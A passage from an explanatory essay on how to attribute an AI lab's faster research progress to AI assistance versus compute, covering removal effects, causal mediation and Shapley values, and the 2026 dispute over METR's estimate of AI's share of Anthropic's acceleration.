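If the example lab's researchers had slowed down this much, losing AI would reduce labour to 8/20 = 0.4 of its original level. Growth would fall to 0.67, lower than before the lab had either AI or its extra chips. The loss would be 115 percent of the gain. After some months the researchers might recover their old skills, which would return labour to 1 and reduce the loss to 85 percent. If the lab also doubled its staff over the following year, the loss would fall to 55 percent. A company planning for a week's outage should use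 a figure near the top of this range, while a government considering a permanent ban should use a lower one.

Given time, people can also change what they work on. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Without AI, a document takes her one hour and a pull request takes five; with AI, each takes one hour. METR assumes that the value of her day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so she does best by spending half of her eight hours on each. She writes 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day without AI, and 4 of each with it.

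Without AI, she would need 24 hours instead of 8 to finish the same 4 documents and 4 pull requests, so AI appears to have made her three times as productive. But she wouldn't choose to write so many pull requests by hand. If she returned to her old mix of tasks, her day would be worth 45 percent of what it was with AI, which means AI made her 2.24 times as productive. On her old tasks alone, AI cuts the work from 8 hours to 4.8, making her 1.67 times as fast.

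*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives a general model of this. If people divide their time well, the rise in the value of their work lies between the speed-up on their old tasks and the speed-up on their new ones. The gap between the two speed-ups is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. A lab would therefore overstate its dependence on AI if it estimated how long people would need to do everything its agents did last month. A survey by METR (2026) fits this pattern. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported rise in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times.

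### Compute that AI brought with it

The removal measure holds the other inputs fixed, but some of them would change if the AI disappeared. The chips that ran the agents could run experiments instead. If this raised the example lab's experiment compute from 2 to 2.5, growth without AI would be 1.43 instead of 1.33, and the loss would fall from 85 to 81 percent of the gain.

Induced compute has the opposite effect. If the lab would not have bought its extra chips without AI, the whole gain of 2.2 depended on AI, as in the earlier example. If it would have bought half of the extra compute anyway, growth without AI would have been 1.2, and AI's figure would be 91 percent.

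Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, deals with causes that act partly through other causes. The total effect of AI is everything that follows from adopting it, including any chips the lab buys as a result. Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the direct effect as what remains after holding all intermediate variables constant. Compute is the intermediate variable here, and the indirect effect is the part of AI's influence that passes through it.

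In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. UC Davis' *Causal Mediation* gives the standard rule that the indirect effect equals the change in the intermediate variable times what each unit of it adds to the outcome. If AI directly added 2 units of growth and also led a lab to buy three batches of chips, each adding half a unit, the direct effect would be 2, the indirect effect 1.5 and the total 3.5. The guide lists interaction among the cases where this approach fails.

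In the running example, the direct and indirect effects of AI don't add up to its total effect. If we again assume that AI induced all of the extra compute, its total effect is 2.2. Its direct effect, with compute held at its old level, is its solo effect of 0.78. Its indirect effect is the 0.33 gained when the lab has the chips that AI would have led it to buy, but not the AI. The two effects sum to only 1.11 because they leave out the interaction term.

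Changing one of the comparisons makes the sum of the direct and indirect effects exact. Measuring the direct effect with the new compute gives 1.87 + 0.33 = 2.2, and measuring the indirect effect with AI in place gives 0.78 + 1.42 = 2.2. These correspond to the same two orders of adding the inputs as before. But because AI led to the new compute, both effects now count toward AI's total, and the order changes only how much of AI's influence we say passed through compute.

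AI and compute can also depend on each other. If the agents could not run without the new chips, removing the chips would also remove the AI, and the total effect of the compute would also be 2.2. AI and compute would each account for 100 percent of the gain, just as each of Parfit's four rescuers saves all one hundred miners.

Whether to include induced compute depends on what one wants to predict. A regulator who wants to know how fast a lab could improve if chip supplies were frozen needs the direct effect at the frozen level of compute. Estimating how different the past year would have been without AI requires the total effect, which depends on how many chips the lab would have bought anyway. That number can't be determined from purchase records, and the same uncertainty affects estimates of how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI.

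## The Shapley value as an average over orders

In the running example, AI gets 35 percent of the gain if it is added first and 85 percent if it is added last. Someone who sees no reason to prefer either order could take the average. The Shapley value, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in the early 1950s, is this average extended to any number of inputs. AI's share is (0.78 + 1.87)/2 = 1.32 units of growth, or 60 percent of the gain, and compute's is (1.42 + 0.33)/2 = 0.88 units, or 40 percent. Unlike the losses from removing each input, these shares add up to 2.2, the total gain.

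### The formula

Shapley developed his value for cooperative games, in which players work together and share what they earn. Each player receives the average, over all possible orders of the players, of what he adds to those ahead of him. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, applied this to a landlord and the peasants who farm his field. Suppose one peasant could grow a crop worth 4 on the field, and two could grow a crop worth 6. The landlord adds nothing if he comes first, 4 if he comes second and 6 if he comes last, so he gets 3.33 and each peasant gets 1.33. If competition instead paid each peasant what the last one adds, as in Euler's theorem, each would earn 2 and the landlord would keep the remaining 2.

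For an AI lab, the players are the inputs. Let v(S) be the gain in growth when the inputs in the set S move to their new levels and the others stay at their old ones. In the running example, v is 0.78 for AI alone, 0.33 for compute alone and 2.2 for both. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives a formula equivalent to this one, in which φ<sub>i</sub> is the credit to input i, n is the number of inputs and |S| is the number of inputs in S:

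φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the inputs in S come before i and the rest come after it. With two inputs, each fraction is one half. With three, it is one third when S is empty or contains both other inputs, and one sixth when S contains only one of them.

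In the earlier example with three causes (AI, new staff and new compute), AI's share of the gain was 27 percent when added first, 55 percent when added last, and 20 or 61 percent when added second. Weighting the first two figures by one third each and the other two by one sixth each gives AI 41 percent. The new staff get about 20 percent and compute gets about 40 percent.

### Why four axioms leave one answer

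The Shapley value, as an average over orders, is the only rule for dividing credit that satisfies four axioms. *Efficiency* requires the credits to add up to the whole gain. *Symmetry* requires equal credit for two inputs that add the same amount to every combination of the others. The *null player* axiom requires no credit for an input that adds nothing to any combination. *Additivity* requires an input's credit for the sum of two gains to equal the sum of its credits for each gain.

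With two inputs, the proof is short. We can divide the running example into three imaginary gains: 0.78 that needs only AI, 0.33 that needs only compute, and 1.09 that needs both. Compute is a null player in the gain that needs only AI, so AI gets all 0.78, and compute gets all 0.33 for the same reason. In the gain that needs both, each input adds nothing alone and 1.09 once the other is there, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them half. By additivity, AI gets 0.78 + 0.54 = 1.32 in total. The production function left open how to divide the interaction term, but under the axioms it must be divided equally.

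Symmetry is the obvious axiom to dispute. AI multiplied research labour by eight while compute only doubled, and the two changes may have cost very different amounts, but symmetry depends only on what each input adds to each combination. Anyone who thinks the larger or more expensive change deserves more of the joint gain has to reject the axiom.

Additivity is less intuitive, but it excludes the main rival rule, which divides the joint gain in proportion to what each input adds alone and gives AI 70 percent. Suppose a lab has two research programmes, and its total growth is the sum of theirs. In the first, AI alone would add 3, compute alone 1 and both together 8. In the second, each alone would add 1 and both together 2. The proportional rule credits AI with 6 in the first programme and 1 in the second, a total of 7. For the lab as a whole, AI alone adds 4, compute alone 2 and both together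 10, so the same rule gives AI 6.67. The Shapley value gives AI 6 either way. Under the proportional rule, a company could change its reported figure just by reorganising its accounts.

The theorem is about a rule for dividing every possible gain, and additivity compares one gain with others. For a single lab, AI's share could be anything from 35 to 85 percent and the credits would still add up to 100. The theorem also doesn't show that AI caused 60 percent of this gain in some deeper sense. According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley's 1953 proof covered superadditive games, in which separate groups never produce less together than apart. AI agents and new hires who compete for the same scarce compute don't form such a game, since each group alone adds 0.78 but both together add only 0.875. But the theorem also holds over the class of all games, and symmetry gives each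 group half the credit. The removal measure gave each just 11 percent.

### Two studies of past progress

Researchers have used the Shapley value to divide past progress in AI. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, studied models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection. They fitted a formula for accuracy:

accuracy = s(C) × s(D), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

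Here C rises with the logarithm of training compute and D with the logarithm of the number of training images. Both also contain a term that rises with the year to represent better algorithms. Compute and data are complements because the formula multiplies C by D, so Erdil and Besiroglu couldn't calculate the contributions directly from the coefficients. Instead, they changed the year, compute and data from their old values to their new ones, one at a time, in all six orders and averaged the results.

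Between AlexNet, the best-known early model, from 2012, and the later ResNeXt-101, the predicted error fell by 24 percentage points, while the number of training images did not change. The method attributes 70.6 percent of that improvement to algorithms and 29.3 percent to compute.

The researchers repeated the calculation in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for an accuracy of p. On this scale, going from 98 to 99 percent accuracy is a much larger gain than going from 50 to 51. The table gives three of their eleven comparisons.

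| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data | Algorithms, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | No change | 70.6% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% | 40.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% | 24.0% |

No share in any of the eleven comparisons moved by more than 2.4 percentage points. The choice of models mattered much more, since the share for algorithms ranged from about 25 to 71 percent.

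*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Its formula for a model's prediction error has one term that shrinks as the model gets more parameters and another that shrinks as it gets more training text. Both terms also shrink over time as algorithms improve. The four inputs are therefore more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. The oldest model in the paper's comparisons is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads text one word at a time.

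| Comparison | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| RNN (2012) to Transformer (2018) | 40.8% | 26.3% | 3.7% | 29.2% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 (2021) | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

Ho and colleagues concluded that larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. They think algorithms' share fell over time because spending on compute grew so fast, and they found no clear sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

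Neither study treats AI assistance as an input. Both count anything that made later models better at the same size as an improvement in algorithms, whether a person or an AI found it. This hardly matters for the years they cover, because AI did little of the research. A repeat of the method in 2026 would combine the work of AI and people in the same terms. It would probably count AI-written training data as better use of data, because Ho and colleagues' formula doesn't separate higher-quality data from algorithms that learn more from the same data.

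Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, instead used the Shapley value to divide up the variation in benchmark scores across 809 language models. Training compute accounted for 32 percent of the variation across all the models and 45 percent across those from major developers. Compute's share depends on the population of models, just as Lewontin warned about genes and height. AI assistance is not an input here either, so its effects would be part of the differences between companies, periods or individual models.

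### How finely to list the inputs

Symmetry treats each listed input as one player, so someone has to decide what counts as an input. That decision can change AI's share even if nothing in the lab changes.

Suppose a lab's growth doubles if it has both AI and more compute, and otherwise stays the same. In each order, the input added last gets all the credit. AI comes last in half the orders, so it gets one half. If we list compute as two necessary inputs, chips and electricity, AI comes last in only a third of the orders and gets one third. If we also list the network that connects the chips, AI gets one quarter. If we instead keep compute as one input and split AI into two necessary inputs, such as coding agents and agents that analyse results, AI's total share rises to two thirds.

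The effect is weaker in the running example, where AI has a solo effect that it keeps however we list compute.

| Compute listed as | AI's share, fixed proportions | AI's share, running example |
|---|---|---|
| One input | 50% | 60% |
| Chips and electricity | 33% | 52% |
| Chips, electricity and network | 25% | 48% |

How the parts relate to each other also matters. If we list the new compute as two equal batches of chips, each useful without the other, AI's share in the running example stays at 60 percent.

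*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), a post about measuring the good that charities do, gives a practical example in which an Indian state pays for enough vaccination to reach 30 percent of its 10 million people, and a charity's reminders raise this to 35 percent. If the government counts as one player, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, half of the extra 500,000. If ten government bodies are all necessary and each counts as a player, the charity shares the extra vaccinations equally with them and gets credit for about 45,000.

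Duplicates cause a related problem. If either AI agents or new staff could do all of a lab's extra work, each gets half the credit. If the lab then subscribes to a second, equally good set of agents that it doesn't need, the two sets together get two thirds. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that a player who copies its resource and enters twice never loses in a submodular game, one in which players add less as more of the others join. Strong complements can reverse the result. If growth requires both compute and a coding assistant, each gets half. Adding a second, interchangeable assistant raises compute's share to two thirds and leaves each assistant with one sixth, so AI's total falls to one third.

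Shapley found the same pattern in a market for gloves, where only a matching pair has value. The owner of the only right glove gets half of the dollar if there is one left glove and two thirds if there are two. The increase makes sense as a forecast of bargaining, because the owners of the left gloves compete, but it is harder to defend as a measure of AI's contribution to research, because the spare assistant changed nothing in the lab.

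### Baselines, scales and combinations nobody has observed

The formula also requires a baseline, the level at which an input counts as absent. In the running example, the baseline is the lab as it was before AI and the extra chips. If the lab already had an older model that raised research labour to 4, growth started at 1.6, the total gain is 1.6, and replacing the older model accounts for 22 percent of that gain. If "absent" means no research labour and no compute at all, growth is zero unless both are present, so each gets half of the final 3.2, and the split would be equal for any amounts of labour and compute.

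Machine-learning researchers know this problem well from using the Shapley value to explain a model's predictions. The players are then facts about a case, such as a loan applicant's age and income, and it is unclear what it means for someone's age to be absent. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that such data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

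Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared several ways of applying the formula and found that they give very different answers, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". Some methods give credit to facts that the model doesn't use. This could also happen in a comparison of AI labs. Suppose AI does nothing useful, but every lab that has it also bought eight times as much compute. An analyst who estimates AI's solo effect from the average growth of labs with AI would find a gain of 0.78, all of it due to the extra compute. If the analyst assigns the same 0.78 to compute alone and to both together, the formula gives AI half. The null player axiom does not prevent this, because AI is no longer a null player in the analyst's estimates. Sundararajan and Najmi propose a version with a fixed baseline and prove that it is unique, but the analyst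 still has to choose the baseline.

The scale of measurement matters less in the running example, where AI's Shapley share is 60 percent in units of growth, 62 percent in logarithms and 64 percent in months saved per step. This is consistent with the small differences that Erdil and Besiroglu found.

The split is more sensitive when the outcome is yes-or-no. If the outcome is whether growth reaches 1.5, AI alone is enough and compute alone is not, so AI gets all the credit. If the threshold is 3, the lab needs both, so AI gets half. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, reported similar differences when they explained one model's output as a probability, as log-odds and as a decision to accept or reject. The most important factor could change from one explanation to another, and so could whether a factor raised or lowered the result.

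The language-model study shows a larger difference between measures. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold from 2014 to 2023, including a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Algorithms account for 42 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale, but the Shapley split gives them only 19 percent of the fall in prediction error between the 2012 network and GPT-3. The two figures cover different periods and models, so the choice of measure explains only part of the gap.

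A more basic difficulty is that the formula requires the output for every combination of old and new inputs. With four inputs there are 16 combinations, and a lab observes only two, the start and the end. The other 14 have to be estimated with a formula fitted to data. For instance, comparing the 2012 network with GPT-3 requires the error of a model as large as GPT-3 trained with 2012 methods, and the error of a tiny model trained with 2021 methods. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain close to 22,000-fold in their data, and they warn that recent methods might do little for small models. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on scale-dependent innovations support that warning.

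Some combinations of inputs are impossible. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that their formula will predict the accuracy of a model trained on more images than its compute could process. To calculate AI assistance's share, we would need to know how fast a lab would progress with today's AI and the compute budget of ten years ago, which could probably not run today's AI at all. If we treat the AI as useless in that combination, so that it adds nothing without the new chips, its share in the running example falls from 60 to 42 percent. If we left the combination out instead, we would no longer be averaging over all orders. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) notes that critics of popular methods for explaining models object that these methods don't handle such dependencies between inputs.

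AI's Shapley share also remains uncertain because σ is uncertain. In the running example, the share rises from 60 to 74 percent as σ rises from 0.5 to 1. This range is about half as wide as the range when AI is added first, because AI's share when it is added last hardly changes.

### What the variants repair

Several variants of the Shapley value deal with some of these problems. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, puts the inputs into groups and averages only over orders in which the members of each group are next to each other. In the fixed-proportions case, if chips and electricity form one group, AI comes last in half of these orders, so its share is again one half, however many parts of the compute we list.

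This removes the effect of long lists, but someone has to choose the groups. If the lab bought its chips to run agents, one could reasonably put AI and chips in one group and electricity in another. AI would then come last in only a quarter of the permitted orders and get one quarter. The overlap between AI assistance and compute, which made the inputs hard to define, also makes the groups hard to define.

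The Aumann–Shapley value treats each input as a mass of tiny units instead of a single block. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, developed it for games in which no individual player has any special significance. In a random order of very many units, those ahead of any given unit are almost always a fair sample of the whole. All inputs therefore rise together, and each unit gets its marginal product when it arrives. For research labour, the credit is

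(L₁ − L₀) × ∫ F<sub>L</sub>(L<sub>t</sub>, K<sub>t</sub>) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

where L<sub>t</sub> and K<sub>t</sub> move in a straight line from the old inputs to the new ones. In the running example this gives AI 52 percent, the same as for a lab whose inputs rise by fixed amounts every month. The figure does not change if we list chips and electricity separately, because only the total amount of usable compute at each point matters.

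However, the straight line depends on the units. If we measure inputs by their logarithms, a straight line means constant rates of growth, and AI gets 58 percent. The method also assumes that half of an input is meaningful, which is true of chips and hours of work, but a lab can't adopt half of a newly released model.

Asymmetric versions drop the symmetry axiom and give some orders more weight than others. If orders with AI first get a quarter of the weight and orders with AI last get the rest, AI's share is 0.25 × 35 + 0.75 × 85, or 72.5 percent. Unequal weights are useful when some orders are impossible or when we know that one input led to another. Allowing only one order is the same as adding inputs in sequence. The theorem no longer gives a single answer, because the shares depend on the weights, which have to be justified separately.

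### Credit and decisions

Sempere's post, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, started a long argument over what the Shapley value is for. He compared it with the removal measure, which he called the counterfactual, and argued that people working in groups should maximise their Shapley values instead.

In one example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. A joint project needs $2,000 and would produce 15 units of good, while two smaller projects need $1,000 each and would produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both fund the joint project, each can claim all 15 units as counterfactual impact, which is more than the 10 from a smaller project. But the two smaller projects would produce 20 units in total, 5 more than the joint project. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a smaller one, so by this measure both would choose the smaller projects.

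The example depends on what Alice expects. If she thinks Bob will fund a smaller project, her gift to the joint one would achieve nothing, so counterfactual reasoning also favours the other smaller project. Alice and Bob make the wrong choice only if each expects the other to choose the joint project.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that Parfit's arguments against the share-of-the-total view apply here too. Suppose Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project and can't get the money back. Alice can now produce 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding something else. If she still counts her share of the joint project as 7.5, she will choose the worse option. Ord suggested taking Bob's payment as given and using the Shapley value only among people who have yet to decide. Another commenter answered that this is the correct way to calculate the Shapley value, not a criticism of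 it. But once Bob's payment is taken as given, Alice is the only player left, and her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a later post on the forum, argued that few decisions are as fixed as Bob's. Large charities give every year, and other donors react to them. The post originally presented the Shapley value as the correct way to think about cooperation. In the comments, a reader constructed a case with three teams that could each try to make a vaccine. Each attempt costs 2 and has an independent 50 percent chance of success, and at least one success is worth 8. The expected net value is 2 with one or two attempts, but only 1 with three. Each team's Shapley value is then an equal share of that 1, or one third. Because this is positive, all three might go ahead. A third team that used counterfactual value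 would not, because its attempt adds 1 in expected value and costs 2.

A defender pointed out that a team should compare its Shapley value with that of its other options, not with zero. But calculating the best number of attempts directly is easier, and a group that can do this doesn't need to divide the credit first. Another commenter argued more generally that Shapley values add up to the value of what everyone does together, so a group that maximises their sum is maximising that total. The post's author then conceded that Shapley values were "the wrong tool" for such decisions, but maintained that counterfactual reasoning can discourage cooperation.

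Critics of the counterfactual made a weaker argument when they objected that its figures add up to more than the total. One commenter replied that the figures were never meant to be added. Sempere accepted that the counterfactual is well defined but objected to using it to assign impact within a group.

For AI research, this suggests using the two measures for different purposes. A lab dividing a bonus pool of 2.2 units among the teams that supplied its inputs can't pay 1.87 for AI and 1.42 for compute, because these add up to more than the pool. The Shapley credits of 1.32 and 0.88 add up to exactly 2.2. Some legal scholars have proposed dividing liability among several wrongdoers in the same way. A government considering a ban on AI assistance instead needs to know how much growth would remain without it. Subtracting AI's Shapley credit from the lab's growth of 3.2 gives 1.88, but growth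 would actually fall to 1.33.

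## The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

Two estimates of AI's share of a real capability gain appeared in November 2026. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the company's acceleration at the time. On 28 November, Tadepalli (2026) replied in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share falls below half if we also credit the extra experiment compute that faster researchers would have needed.

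### METR's assessment

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, benchmark scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

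The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Including unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace hasn't otherwise changed.

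| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate can fall to 1.1 or rise to 2.9 under other assumptions about how question difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 arose either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The overall judgement also draws on evidence that METR couldn't publish, and the team was not unanimous.

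This uncertainty affects attribution as much as the dispute over AI's share does. Crediting AI with 80 percent of the gain means that AI added 0.08 times the old pace if the pace rose to only 1.1 times its old level, but 1.52 times the old pace if it rose to 2.9 times that level.

The baseline matters too, because a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would make the later increase look larger. METR's baseline covers 19 months, but some accounts shorten it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compares the current pace with that of "a year ago".

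METR's 80 percent figure is a subjective estimate for October 2026, not an average over the year. METR thought other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI had since become the main cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

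Outsiders can't check how METR reached this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A production-function calculation would need such numbers. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research. Publishing everything might not have settled the dispute, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

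The answer mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, asked how much AI must have sped up researchers if it had roughly doubled the pace of progress. She hadn't seen the redacted evidence, so she worked backwards in three steps from that doubling.

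The first step goes from overall progress to research methods. Because effective compute is a product of training compute and efficiency gains, its growth is the sum of the growth from each. Suppose efficiency gains supplied a fraction s of the old growth, and training compute still grows as it did before. If efficiency now improves m times as fast and overall progress has doubled, then

s × m + (1 − s) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s

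If s is two thirds, m is 2.5, and if s is one half, m is 3. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. The calculation of m assumes that doubling the pace on a benchmark index means doubling the growth of effective compute.

The second step estimates how much labour the faster improvement in methods would require. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute are about equally important. She also assumes that experiment compute has not grown faster than before. The rate at which researchers improve efficiency is then proportional to the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold rise in that rate requires four to nine times the labour.

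The third step allows for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. More staff and compute used to offset this, but a lab that advances twice as fast also uses up the easy ideas faster. AI would have to keep adding labour just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10, though she says it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

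A tenfold speed-up means each researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

She also notes that Anthropic's staff reported about a 12-fold speed-up from internal models. However, this figure came from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR's own pilot found a 1.8-fold speed-up, but it compared two AI models with each other, so it can't confirm a figure for working with AI versus without it.

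Other models give different answers for the same doubling. Ryan Greenblatt's model, which Redwood Research published, requires a 5.3-fold labour speed-up before diminishing returns. His post puts the figure at about 8 in the AI Futures Project's model. In its document on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it then observed, or roughly a 40-fold uplift. Greenblatt doubted this estimate. He guessed at the time that AI was making Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, which his model converts to overall progress 1.18 times as fast as without AI. If his guess was right and AI alone caused the doubling, the labour speed-up must have more than tripled within months.

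More experiment compute would make the doubling easier to explain. In Cotra's equal-weight model, if experiment compute rises in step with labour, progress in methods rises in the same proportion, so labour has to rise only two- to threefold instead of four- to ninefold. Kwa estimates that an eightfold rise in code output made researchers 2.83 times as productive. In Greenblatt's model, that would make overall progress 1.51 times as fast if experiment compute were unchanged, and 2.22 times as fast if it had also risen 2.83-fold.

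Experiment compute matters even more when it is a strong complement to labour. If the running example's formula described progress in methods, that progress could at most double with the old compute, so no amount of labour could raise it to the 2.5 times that an overall doubling requires. With 1.5 times the compute, a labour speed-up of 7.5 times would be enough.

### Why compute might rise with labour

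Tadepalli's reply starts from the incentive to add experiment compute. If AI lets researchers write and test more ideas, a lab gains more from each extra chip it gives them. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which

software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × (experiment compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

If AI multiplies labour by u and compute stays fixed, progress becomes u<sup>0.55</sup> times as fast, and the marginal product of compute rises by the same factor. If the price of compute and the value of progress are unchanged, the lab should add compute until its marginal product returns to the old level. In this formula the marginal product depends only on the ratio of labour to compute, so compute must also rise u-fold. Progress then becomes u<sup>0.55</sup> × u<sup>0.45</sup> = u times as fast.

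On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of this increase and compute for 45 percent, whatever the value of u. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the result of applying this split to METR's figure:

AI assistance: 80% × 0.55 = 44%

Experiment compute: 80% × 0.45 = 36%

The other 20 percent remains unexplained.

METR's interviews offer some support for the idea that compute mattered. According to Brinsa, one researcher recalled that coding an idea could take up to two days, so some experiments never happened, and said that the staff test many more with AI. Another described the staff as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". These remarks suggest that demand for compute rose, but they don't show how much more of it the researchers received.

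METR's statements about compute don't settle this either. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. It also expected no significant compute bottleneck in the coming year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers this forecast important. Tadepalli agrees with the forecast, but his reason is that he thinks Anthropic can give its researchers more compute.

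The 44 percent depends on the exponents. Greenblatt considered exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, which would raise AI's share of the acceleration to 56 percent. He also considered the reverse somewhat plausible, which would lower it to 24 percent. To get close to METR's 80 percent, labour would need an exponent of about 0.9 or more, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Under Cobb-Douglas, a lab that spends efficiently divides its budget in proportion to the exponents. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that staff cost less than experiment compute, so labour's exponent should be below 0.55 on that evidence. But AI agents also do research labour, and including the cost of running them would raise labour's exponent.

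AI's share also depends on whether the gain is measured in levels or logarithms. METR's 80 percent seems to be a share of the increase in pace, while the 55 percent is a share of the increase in its logarithm. Suppose labour and experiment compute each rise 2.5-fold, which would roughly double overall progress. Measured in levels, AI accounts for 44 percent of the gain if we add it first and 66 percent if we add it last. Multiplying by METR's 80 percent gives 35 or 53 percent of the whole acceleration, and the Shapley value, which averages the two orders, gives 44 percent. Under these methods, AI's share is therefore below half unless AI is added last.

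### Costs, delays and stronger complements

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last. He accepts that this is probably false, because Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and from paying customers. If compute gets more expensive as Anthropic uses more, it adds less, and AI's own share of the acceleration rises. The table shows this effect in Greenblatt's formula. The last column assumes, as Tadepalli does, that AI and the added compute together caused 80 percent of the acceleration.

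| Marginal cost of compute each time its use doubles | Rise in compute if AI quadruples labour | AI's part of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4-fold | 55% | 44% |
| Rises by 15% | 2.8-fold | 62.5% | 50% |
| Doubles | 1.6-fold | 77.5% | 62% |
| Rises 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli points to the last case, arguing that AI's part would reach 80 percent only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, which is very steep. But ruling out such a steep rise is far from enough to support his headline claim, because a rise of just 15 percent per doubling brings AI's share of the whole acceleration up to half. A rise of that size seems quite possible, since Anthropic competes for scarce chips and gives up revenue when it takes them from customers.

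Slow reallocation has a similar effect. A lab might know that its researchers need more compute but take months to free it. For AI's part of the joint effect to reach 80 percent, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if leading labs were not constantly concerned with how they allocate compute. But AI's share of the whole acceleration would reach half even if a lab had made about three quarters of the adjustment, measured in logarithms.

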